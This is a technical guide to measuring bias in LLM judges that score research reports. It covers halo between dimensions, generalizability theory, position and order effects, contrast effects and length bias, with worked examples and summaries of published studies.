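If insight and readability scores correlate at 0.72 and each has a reliability of 0.80, the correlation corrected for random error is 0.72/0.80 = 0.90. This means the two scores would rank the reports in nearly the same order without random error. But the correction doesn't remove errors that the two dimensions share, so the correlation could be high because the more insightful reports are also more readable, or because the judge doesn't score the two dimensions separately.

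A team can separate these causes by correlating one judge's insight scores with another judge's readability scores. An impression that only one judge has cannot raise this correlation. Suppose this correlation is 0.56, and the two judges' scores for the same dimension correlate at 0.80. Dividing 0.56 by 0.80 gives a corrected correlation of 0.70, so the judges' individual impressions account for the rise from 0.70 to 0.90. But 0.70 is still too high if both judges overrate long reports on every dimension.

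The estimate is also imprecise. With 72 reports, the 95% interval for a raw correlation of 0.72 runs from 0.59 to 0.82. Even if the reliabilities are known exactly, the corrected interval runs from 0.73 to slightly above 1.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, use a related measure, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which compares correlations between individual items. For a research report, the items could be the criteria under each dimension. If criteria from different dimensions correlate at 0.40 on average, and criteria within the two dimensions correlate at 0.50 and 0.45, the ratio is 0.40/√(0.50 × 0.45) = 0.84. By convention, a ratio above 0.85 is a sign that two dimensions overlap too much.

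### Correlating what overall quality leaves unexplained

Another approach is to remove each report's overall quality from the scores and correlate what remains. The analyst estimates the overall quality of each report, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each dimension, and uses them to predict every score. Suppose a report averages 6 over all judges and dimensions, Judge 1 scores half a point below average, and insight scores are generally one point below average. The predicted insight score is 4.5, so if Judge 1 gives the report a 6, the residual is 1.5. If Judge 1's residuals for insight and readability tend to be high on the same reports, something other than overall quality is affecting both scores.

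The result depends heavily on whose scores are used to estimate overall quality. If the estimate comes only from the judge's own four dimension scores, the four residuals for each report add up to zero. If the residuals also have equal variance, their average correlation is always −0.33, however strong the halo effect is. If the estimate comes from a large panel, and the judge likes a report more or less than the panel does, that difference appears in all four residuals and raises their correlation.

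A positive correlation between dimensions can also be legitimate. Comprehensiveness and insight may really have more in common with each other than with readability, and a single overall quality score cannot represent this difference.

### Multivariate generalizability theory

Multivariate generalizability theory estimates the covariance of the real qualities separately from the covariance of the errors. It extends the G-study to pairs of dimensions by replacing squared deviations with products of deviations. Suppose the three judges from the earlier worked example also score the same four reports for readability.

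| Report | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Mean | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The report means for insight differ from their overall mean by 2, 0, −1 and −1. For readability, the differences are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Multiplying each report's two differences gives 2, 0, 1 and 1, which sum to 4. Each mean comes from three scores and there are three degrees of freedom, so the mean product for reports is 3 × 4/3 = 4.

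On report B, Judge 2's residual is 1 and Judge 3's is −1 for both insight and readability. For every other combination of judge and report, at least one of the two residuals is zero, so the products of the residuals add up to 2. Dividing 2 by the six degrees of freedom gives an error covariance of 0.333. The covariance of the universe scores is then (4 − 0.333)/3 = 1.222.

| | Insight variance | Readability variance | Covariance | Correlation |
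|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe scores | 1.778 | 1.111 | 1.222 | 0.87 |
| Errors | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.50 |

The error correlation of 0.50 is the evidence of halo, because it would be close to zero if the judges scored the two dimensions separately, no matter how closely the real qualities were related.

Running each judge several times makes it possible to split the error covariance between dimensions further, into two parts. One part comes from a judge's bias for or against a particular report, which recurs in every run. The other comes from errors that the dimensions share only within a single run. Scoring each dimension in a separate call removes only the second part.

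Four reports are far too few for a real study, and even 30 objects may not be enough. Song and colleagues applied the method to the two kinds of writing task in their exam, stories and emails, instead of to its dimensions. Their variance components for the models' delivery scores imply that students' universe scores on the two tasks correlate at 1.04, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Like any G-study based only on judges' scores, the method also counts errors that all the judges share as real quality.

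### Damaging one dimension at a time

Editing the reports overcomes this limitation because the experimenter knows which quality has changed. The procedure has four steps:

- Make several damaged copies of each report. For example, remove a subtopic to reduce comprehensiveness, replace the analysis with plain summaries of the same sources to reduce insight, and shuffle the paragraphs within each section to reduce readability.
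- Make a control copy with harmless rewording, to measure the effect of editing itself.
- Have experts check a sample of the copies to confirm that each edit damaged only the intended dimension.
- Score every version with the same judge configuration and subtract the original report's scores.

The results form a table like this one, which uses invented figures.

| Damaged dimension | Change in comprehensiveness | Change in insight | Change in readability |
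|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Insight | −0.3 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Readability | −0.9 | −1.0 | −2.2 |

A judge that scored the dimensions separately would show large drops only on the diagonal. Shuffling the paragraphs lowers the comprehensiveness score by 0.9 points even though the report still covers the same material, which suggests a halo effect. Removing a subtopic lowers the insight score by 0.8 points, but this is harder to interpret because the missing passage may have contained some of the report's best analysis.

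If the change in a score varies between reports with a standard deviation of one point, about 34 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect on the wrong dimension. No published study appears to have run this test on long research reports.

### Correlated criteria in a chatbot benchmark

Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions. In a single response, each judge compared an answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, decided how to weight these criteria, and gave an overall verdict. The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which are now old models.

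The paper may be right to conclude that the judges cannot properly tell the criteria apart, but much of the correlation between scores could be true halo, meaning that the qualities being scored are themselves correlated. The systems in this test ranged from GPT-4 to a 2022 model with only 125 million parameters, and a model that weak will write answers that are incorrect, incomplete and badly written.

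Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed considerably but the ranking of the systems hardly did, so the researchers argue that joint scoring did not cause the problem. But these systems are so unequal that the ranking could stay the same despite a large halo effect.

They also tested whether the five criterion scores explained the overall verdict, using a regression that allowed for curved relationships and interactions.

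| Judge | Variance in overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The criterion scores left most of the variance in the overall verdict unexplained for the two open-weight judges but not for the two OpenAI models. A halo effect alone would not cause this, because a single strong impression would push the criterion scores and the overall verdict in the same direction.

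Two features of the study probably account for part of the unexplained variance. Judges were instructed to reconsider the weights for each question, which a regression with one set of weights cannot reproduce. The software also recorded a tie whenever it failed to read a score, which happened at least 13% of the time for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning.

Averaging can hide a mismatch between a judge's overall verdicts and its scores on individual criteria. After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings of whole systems, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in those ratings. DeepResearch Bench avoids the mismatch because its judge gives no separate overall verdict.

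### A comparison with human raters that reversed

Human raters also show halo, so Sunkavalli tested whether model judges show more of it. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between a rater's residuals on different dimensions, after using a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, rater severity and dimension difficulty.

Before collecting data, Sunkavalli registered the main comparison, between judges' scores on five competencies in Portuguese essays and trained raters' scores on English essays. The judges averaged 0.264 and the human raters 0.148, a gap just above the planned threshold of 0.10. But the human average combined raters on one set of English essays, whose values were between 0.00 and 0.07, with raters on the other set, whose values were 0.26. The judges and human raters also scored essays in different languages, using different rubrics.

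Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same English essays as the human raters, on the same dimensions, and the result reversed.

| English essays | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed a stronger halo effect on either set than the human rater with the stronger effect. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the extra check came after the first result and might not have happened if that result had been different.

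The check on the same essays was probably also biased in the judges' favor. The same human raters had values from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model used only human scores, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the 11 judges. The 11 judges probably outweighed the two people in the estimate of each essay's quality, so when the human raters disagreed with the judges about an essay, the disagreement appeared in all the human raters' residuals and looked like halo. A fairer comparison would estimate essay quality without the rater under test and give humans and models equal weight.

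### Scoring each dimension in its own call

Scoring each dimension in a separate call appears to reduce halo. Sunkavalli had six low-cost judges score 125 essays again, with a separate call for each of the five competencies. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. The test was exploratory and shows only that the scores became less alike, which could be partly due to extra random error in the separate scores.

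*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines how a verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt. The experiments keep the text the same and change the list of criteria in four ways: expanding it from one criterion to the full set, comparing shorter lists with longer ones, reordering it, and adding irrelevant criteria from other conversations.

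In this test, each HealthBench medical conversation had up to ten criteria. Qwen3-32B's verdicts when judging the criteria together matched its verdicts when judging them separately 88.7% of the time. All of a conversation's verdicts matched in only 36% of cases, largely because of the number of criteria. Ten independent verdicts that each matched 88.7% of the time would all match in about 30% of cases. Random variation did not cause the disagreement, since every model tested gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when it repeated an evaluation.

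Longer lists of criteria caused more interference. On answers to research questions, scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's joint and separate scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Adding irrelevant criteria to the list also changed scores, and all of Qwen3-32B's scores stayed the same for only 20% of the answers.

Interference between dimensions can push their scores apart, which is the opposite of halo. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it scored them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when it scored them together.

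Separate verdicts are not necessarily the better ones. The paper compares both kinds with GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench.

| Judge | Separate verdicts, agreement with GPT-4.1 | Joint verdicts, agreement with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.729 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.801 | 0.795 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.830 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.702 | 0.726 |

The two smallest models agreed more with GPT-4.1 when they judged all the criteria together. According to the paper, a related criterion can provide useful context.

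The proposed remedy is to train a judge so that its joint verdicts match its own separate ones. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the match rate on the research questions from 77% to 91%. On HealthBench, however, agreement between its joint verdicts and GPT-4.1 fell from 0.773 to 0.731, so the training did not make the judge more accurate by that standard.

### Accuracy and cost of separate calls

Human labels provide a stronger test than another model's verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three inexpensive models make 5,003 judgments on texts from seven benchmarks, including essays, chatbot replies and short answers. They ran the judgments once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. Joint scoring was more accurate in 13 of the 27 combinations of judge and dataset, less accurate in 11 and equally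 accurate in three.

Only two differences remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons, and both favored joint scoring. On essays by learners of English, it raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 6.1. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Luna also became less severe, which probably explains some of its overall gain, since its scores had been more than a full level too low on average.

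Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost came from the models' output, including their reasoning, and a judge has to write something about each criterion in either format.

The ratio could be higher for research reports because the input is much longer. Suppose a report has 10,000 tokens, the judge writes 1,000 tokens on each of four dimensions, and an output token costs six times as much as an input token. One joint call then costs as much as 34,000 input tokens. Four separate calls cost as much as 64,000 input tokens, which is 1.9 times as much.

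Prompt caching, a discount for input that the provider has just processed, can remove most of this difference. If repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price, the four calls cost as much as 37,000 tokens, or 1.1 times as much as the joint call. The discount usually applies only to text that is identical from the start of the prompt onward, so the report has to come before the instructions for each dimension. The criterion comes first in Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts, and for Luna the cache covered almost nothing beyond the standard instructions.

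These results don't show that separate calls are generally more accurate. Separate calls are most useful when people will read the individual dimension scores, for example to decide whether an agent needs better analysis or better writing. For a team that needs only a total score, the possible benefit is that errors on different dimensions become less correlated.

### Fuller definitions are not a reliable substitute

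A team might instead keep a single call and define each dimension more carefully. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared prompts that included the full rubric with prompts that gave only the dimension names and the scale. The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, for Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate model in the study.

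| Essay collection | Scores requested | Names only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall score | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| ELLIPSE | Six dimensions | 0.321 | 0.235 |
| DREsS | Three dimensions | 0.414 | 0.394 |

The full rubric helped when the model gave a single overall score but usually hurt when it had to score several dimensions at once. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long definitions interfere with one another. But the overall scores and the dimension scores come from different essays and raters, which may explain the contrast. The full rubric also made Llama 3.1 70B grade more severely on ELLIPSE, moving its average error from −0.66 to −0.83 points, and that shift alone would lower kappa.

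The study measured agreement with people but did not measure halo or test a full definition in a separate call for each dimension. Its general essay rubrics also differ from DeepResearch Bench's task-specific criteria. The results are a reason to try a short prompt in a pilot, but it may not work better.

### How much each dimension counts toward the overall grade

The weights in a scoring formula do not show how much each dimension influences the ranking. A dimension on which every report scores between 7 and 7.5 can hardly change the order, whatever its weight. Its effective weight is its share of the variance of the total:

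effective weight of dimension v = wᵥ × (sum over all dimensions u of wᵤσᵤᵥ) / σ²(total)

Here w is the weight in the formula, and σᵤᵥ is the covariance between dimensions u and v, or the variance when u and v are the same.

Suppose insight and readability each have a weight of 0.5. The standard deviation is 1.5 for insight scores and 0.5 for readability scores, and the two correlate at 0.5, so their covariance is 0.375. Insight contributes 0.5 × (0.5 × 2.25 + 0.5 × 0.375) = 0.656 to the variance of the total score, and readability contributes 0.156. Their effective weights, which are their shares of that variance, are therefore 81% and 19%.

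Random error also adds to this variance, so if the judge scores readability erratically, readability's effective weight rises even though its scores contain no more information. A team can check for this by repeating the calculation with the universe-score variances and covariances from the multivariate G-study.

### How shared errors inflate apparent reliability

Averaging dimensions cancels errors only if the errors are independent. Suppose insight and readability each have a universe-score variance of 1.25 and an error variance of 0.4, with a covariance of 0.75 between their universe scores. The universe-score variance of their mean is (1.25 + 1.25 + 2 × 0.75)/4 = 1.0.

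With independent errors, the error variance of the mean is (0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.2 and the reliability is 1.0/1.2 = 0.83. If halo gives the errors a covariance of 0.3, the error variance is (0.4 + 0.4 + 2 × 0.3)/4 = 0.35 and the reliability is 1.0/1.35 = 0.74. An analyst who studies each dimension separately and assumes independent errors will miss this loss.

Halo raises Cronbach's alpha, the equivalent of KR-20 for graded scores, because alpha counts everything the dimensions have in common as signal, including their shared errors. In this example, alpha rises from 0.63 to 0.78 while the true reliability of the mean falls from 0.83 to 0.74.

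The effect is smaller for human raters in Song and colleagues' data. When the same two raters scored two stories and two emails, the average score had a generalizability coefficient of 0.81. Ignoring the covariance between a rater's errors on the two kinds of task would have raised it to 0.83.

Using a different judge for each dimension makes the errors on different dimensions more independent, although any bias that the judges share will remain. Averaging several judges on every dimension also reduces the error that the dimensions share, because it shrinks the error covariance along with the error variance.

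### When a dimension score adds information

Even a fairly reliable dimension score may not be worth reporting if the total predicts the same quality better. The psychometrician Shelby Haberman proposed a test for this in 2008. It compares how much of the variance in the universe score for a dimension can be predicted from that dimension's observed score and from the observed total. For the dimension's own score, this share is its reliability. For the total, it is

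(covariance of the dimension's universe score with the total)² / (variance of the dimension's universe score × variance of the total)

In the example above with independent errors, the insight score has a reliability of 1.25/1.65 = 0.76. The total is the mean of the two dimensions. It has a variance of 1.2 and a covariance of 1.0 with the universe score for insight, so it predicts 1.0²/(1.25 × 1.2) = 0.67 of the variance in that universe score. This is less than 0.76, so the insight score is worth reporting.

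The result changes if the two real qualities are more strongly correlated. With a universe-score variance of 1.1 for each dimension and a covariance of 0.9, the insight score has a reliability of 0.73, but the total predicts 0.76 of the variance in real insight. The total would then be a better guide to how insightful a report is than the insight score.

Halo can make this test give the wrong answer. With the original variances and an error covariance of 0.3, the total predicts only 0.59 of the variance in insight, so the insight score, at 0.76, is clearly better. But an analyst who assumes independent errors will mistake the shared error for real similarity between the dimensions and calculate 0.78 for the total. The analyst would then drop an insight score that readers need, so analysts should estimate the error covariance before running Haberman's test.

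## Measuring the effects of order, position and length

Scoring each dimension in its own call removes the effect of the dimensions' order, but other order effects remain. Researchers often call all of these effects position bias, though they have different causes, and a test for one can miss the others. For example, swapping the order of two reports won't show whether a judge overlooks errors in the middle of each.

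| What varies | Manipulation | Quantity to report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two reports comes first | Swap the reports | Share of verdicts that reverse, and how often the first report wins | Use both orders and average |
| Order of dimensions in the prompt | Rotate the list | Change in each dimension's mean score with its position | Rotation, or one call per dimension |
| Order of score options | List the options in different orders | Share of choices that fall on each position | Average over three to five random orders |
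| Where in a report a flaw lies | Plant the same flaw early, midway and late | Points lost at each location | A separate check for errors |
| Which report the judge graded before | Grade a report alone, after a strong one and after a weak one | Difference in its score | A fresh context for each report |

### Which report comes first

LongJudgeBench (Chen, Dong and colleagues), a benchmark of long texts, includes a swap test on 263 pairs of creative texts and 90 pairs of medical reviews. A pair counts as inconsistent if the judge picks the same position in both orders, and so a different text each time.

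| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

These texts average about 3,500 and 4,800 tokens, at most about half the length of a typical research report. The benchmark has no swap results for research reports, because its judges score them one at a time.

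A judge that chose at random would be inconsistent on half the pairs, so GPT-4o-mini's 78.7% inconsistency rate requires a strong preference for one position. A rate near 50% is harder to interpret because it could come from guessing or from a positional preference. Counting how often the judge picks the first text helps distinguish the two. If its inconsistent pairs are split about evenly between picking the first text in both orders and picking the second text in both orders, it has no overall preference for either position. A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge of creative writing but matched the human preference only 56% of the time.

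Reversals are less common when one answer is clearly better. On LLMBar's tricky short pairs, Yang and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts and 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's. Across their eight judges, the reversal rate fell as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.96).

Skipping the swap test would be risky even with a strong model. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning nearly eliminated position effects when models answered questions. But in the LongJudgeBench test, Qwen3-32B was less consistent with reasoning than without it. Comparing two long texts of similar quality is a different task from picking out a correct answer, so the first finding may not apply to it.

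The result also depends on how the software reads the verdict. Some evaluation tools use the model's probabilities for its first token instead of letting it write an answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which a judge did not naturally begin its answer with a verdict. Reading the first token gave a reversal rate of 89.7%, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished its answer. Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a team that checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

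### Order as a facet in a G-study

Suppose a judge scores two reports in one prompt, and the team records report A's score minus report B's. Four invented pairs give these differences:

| Pair | A shown first | B shown first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Mean | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Putting A first raises the difference by 1.5 points on average. The method from the earlier worked example gives variance components of 3.33 for pairs, 1.08 for order and 0.17 for the residual. The residual combines noise with any variation between pairs in how much order matters.

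Two reports can be presented in only two orders, so using both covers the whole order facet and cancels the average shift exactly. If each pair appears in only one order, its score difference is off by about 0.75 points in one direction or the other. Choosing the order at random, as DeepConsult does, makes these shifts cancel over many pairs. Random order is therefore adequate for estimating an agent's overall win rate, but choosing between two particular reports requires both orders.

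Averaging does not resolve pairs 2 and 3, on which the judge gave conflicting verdicts. If the residual is noise, each mean has a standard error of √(0.17/2) = 0.29 and a 95% interval of about ±0.57. Pair 2's difference of 0.5 is within that margin, and pair 3's is zero.

This problem is worse when the judge returns only a preference. Suppose it picks the slightly better report 86% of the time when that report comes first and 18% of the time when it comes second. Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of coming first but leaves a success rate of 52%, barely above chance. Narrowing the 95% margin of error to two percentage points would take about 1,300 verdicts, half in each order. A team should record such a pair as a tie or send it to an expert.

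### The order of dimensions and score options

A judge that reads only one report can still be affected by the rubric's layout. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight judges on short stories, news summaries and chatbot answers. In one experiment, they listed the five possible scores and their descriptions in ten different orders, so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored position would choose the score in each position 20% of the time.

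In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had the judge score several dimensions in one call and rotated the list of dimensions. The last column of the table shows how far each dimension's mean score, on a scale from 1 to 5, moved between its best and worst positions. All the figures are for news summaries.

| Judge | Chose the first option | Chose the last option | Average gap due to dimension order |
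|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.21 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.43 |

A team has to test the effects of option order and dimension order separately. The order of the options had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-120B, for example, but moving a dimension within the list changed its mean score by 0.30 points. Dimension order had a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, and the largest gap was 0.80 points. The direction of the effect varied between judges and dimensions, so no single order avoids it for all of them.

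Averaging over a few option orders gives most of the benefit of averaging over many. Three orders achieved 70% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten orders did, and five achieved 87%. Repeating one order ten times achieved only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. The improvement was modest, at most 0.083, and judges with a strong positional preference benefited most.

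Xu and colleagues used eight or 12 orders of the dimensions, which significantly improved the correlation in six of 12 cases. They didn't test how few would be enough. DeepResearch Bench has four dimensions, so four rotations would place each dimension once in every position.

Rotating the order in which qualities are scored evens out the effect of earlier scores but leaves them in the judge's context. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reported that a judge's score for one quality depended too much on the score it had just given another, a form of anchoring. The models in that study are now old, but scoring each quality in a separate call, as Sunkavalli tested, prevents this in any model.

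Changing the judge's instructions reduces the position effect less than changing the order of the options. Telling the judge to ignore option order left the effect at 99% of its original size, while giving it worked examples at both ends of the scale reduced the effect to 66%.

Xu and colleagues also found that averaging over option orders changed which of four answers came first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties probably explain part of this. At a temperature of zero, one fixed order gives nearly the same whole-number score every time, so several answers can share first place until averaging separates them. GPT-OSS-120B's top choice changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even though it had almost no position bias.

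These percentages may not apply to research reports. The judges in the dimension-order experiment returned scores without explanation, whereas DeepResearch Bench's judge writes an analysis before scoring.

### Where in a report a flaw lies

No published experiment appears to have planted the same error early, midway and late in long research reports and compared the quality scores. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They altered one sentence, for example by negating it, and placed up to nine sentences on each side of it. Seven models then rated the altered text's similarity to the original on a scale from 0 to 100.

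With the original surrounding sentences, five of the models penalized an early change by at most about one point more than a late one, but the gap was 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.0 for Gemma 4. The texts had at most 19 sentences and the model was shown both versions, so the experiment measured how heavily a model penalizes a visible change. It did not test whether a model would notice an error in a 10,000-token report.

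*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer texts, mostly Chinese financial documents with planted errors. Six of the nine models were worst at detecting errors in the middle of the text. Qwen3-14B with reasoning scored 22.7% at the beginning, 13.1% in the middle and 20.6% at the end. Each location contained different errors, though, so the ones in the middle may have been harder to find.

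The effect of an error's location could also be hard to detect because judges miss most errors wherever they appear. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers, and two open-weight models detected 12.1% of them. *DREAM* (2026) describes a test on ten research questions in which circular arguments and unsupported claims lowered the DeepResearch Bench judge's scores by only about 9%. The flawed reports often scored higher than the sound ones.

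A direct test would need these steps:

- Choose a short, self-contained passage that would fit in several sections, such as a calculation from figures given in the passage itself.
- Insert it early, midway and late in copies of the same report, once with an error and once without.
- Score all six versions with the same judge configuration, and subtract the flawed version's score from the correct one's at each location.
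- Compare these losses within each report, since reports differ in how much one error matters.

The correct copies are needed because even a correct passage may disrupt one section more than another. The test should also keep the error out of the executive summary, where a judge has good reason to penalize it more heavily because a reader may read nothing else.

If the difference between early and late losses has a standard deviation of one point across reports, about 90 reports would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point effect. That would take 540 gradings and cost about $70 at 13 cents each.

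A team can't fix a location effect by shuffling the report, because that would damage the report. Grading it in pieces can also make error detection worse. When He and colleagues split documents into chunks, the average F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, fell from 30.6% to 20.1%. Some of the errors in the documents were contradictions between distant passages, which a model can't find in a single chunk. Asking the judge separately to check for errors is more promising. In Alharbi's study, an instruction to cross-check claims raised detection to 22.2%, although most errors still went undetected.

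### Which report the judge graded before

Human raters may mark an average essay down after reading several excellent ones. Specialists in essay scoring call this a contrast effect. With a model judge, the effect can occur only when reports share a prompt or a conversation, because a fresh context contains nothing from earlier reports.

Putting several texts in one prompt saves money, but it makes the verdicts depend on one another. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had small open-weight models judge 2,000 items in batches of 25, then judge the same items again in different batches. For models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, changing the batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on harmful comments and short answers, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than renaming the items or rewording the instruction did. For models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, it changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

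Agreement with human labels barely changed for the smaller models, so an accuracy check would have missed the problem. Majority votes over nine orders of the same batch still left 52% to 60% of the reversals, because shuffling a batch does not change which items are in it. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt and caching the shared instructions to limit the cost.

Their results show that neighboring items affect scores, but not that a strong neighbor lowers them. A high score for one report could instead raise the score of the next. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), two of three models gave most passages much lower scores in a batch than individually, except at the very front, so position in the batch also matters. A test for contrast should therefore keep the target report in the same position and change only the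 quality of the report before it.

The reference report in DeepResearch Bench's prompt could also create a contrast, but every report on a task is scored alongside the same reference. Replacing that reference could change the scores, so it is part of the judge configuration.

When an agent revises its work, the previous score can also influence the new one if it stays in the judge's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a useful test in which a judge scores the same text with no history, with a note that it is a revision, and with the note plus an earlier score. The note-only condition is needed because calling a text a revision may raise its score. The condition with an earlier score also adds an attempt number, so a stricter test would keep the wording fixed and change only the earlier score, for example from 2 to 4. The simplest remedy is to remove earlier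 scores from the prompt.

### Accuracy that changes with length

A judge may become less accurate on long reports even if it doesn't give them higher scores. To study this, Chen, Dong and colleagues divided each of their six datasets into four equal groups by length and measured the accuracy of four judges in each group.

| Dataset | Accuracy from the shortest to the longest group |
|---|---|
| RealDeepResearch, research reports | Generally falls |
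| SurGE, scientific surveys | Generally falls |
| VerifyBench, chains of reasoning | Generally falls |
| DeepResearch Bench, research reports | Peaks in the second group |
| WritingPreferenceBench, creative writing | No fall; rises for some judges |
| Medical reviews | No consistent trend |

The two collections of research reports have almost identical median lengths but show different patterns. Length alone therefore doesn't predict accuracy. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as question difficulty, so the falling trends don't prove that length caused the errors.

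The evidence is clearer for finding planted errors. He et al. report that F1 fell from 40.2% to 16.7% as documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,200 words. The longest documents contained about as many errors as the others (3.5 on average, compared with 4.2), but spread over far more text.

A team can check its own judge by comparing how closely the judge agrees with experts on short reports and on long ones. If agreement is lower on long reports, adding points to the judge's scores or subtracting them will not help, because the errors may go in either direction.

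### Scores that reward length

Testing whether a judge rewards length itself requires changing the length without changing the quality. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless filler to answers in LLMBar. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. A team could run an equivalent test on research reports by padding some with repetition, condensing others, and having experts confirm that the substance is unchanged.

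Filler may be too easy a test, because a long report usually contains real information that doesn't answer the question. The report on electric fields in Gaussian, described earlier, got its high score with such information. More broadly, the automated classification in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) attributes about 19% of judges' errors on Chinese research reports to mistaking organization or breadth for depth, compared with under 2% on English scientific questions. A padding test should therefore include a version with accurate but irrelevant sections.

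Another approach is to adjust the scores statistically. A simple model is

score = agent effect + β × (length − reference length) + error

where β is the change in score for each additional word. The analysis then compares the agents as if all their texts had the reference length. Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026), in *NOEVERA*, used a mixed-effects model to adjust scores for answers to technical research questions to a length of 1,240 words. The adjustment was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no ranking changed. This suggests that length did not drive their comparison. It doesn't show that length bias is small elsewhere, because the adjustment would also be small if the systems wrote answers of similar length.

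### When adjusting for length removes real quality

The slope β captures every reason longer reports score higher, including legitimate ones. For example, an agent that finds more relevant evidence needs more words to present it, so adjusting for length penalizes the agent for being thorough.

Suppose scores rise by 0.4 points for every additional 1,000 words, and agent A's reports are 3,000 words longer than agent B's. Adjusting for length then takes 1.2 points away from A's lead. If a padding experiment shows that extra words alone add only 0.1 points per 1,000, they account for 0.3 of those points, and the other 0.9 may reflect better coverage. Subtracting 0.3 would be more defensible. The team should repeat the calculation with the increase per 1,000 words measured by adding irrelevant sections, which is likely to be larger.

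If a team has expert scores, it can instead test whether the gap between the judge's score and the expert's grows with length. This test doesn't count it as bias when the judge scores longer reports higher to the same extent as the experts, but it misses any length bias that the experts share with the judge.

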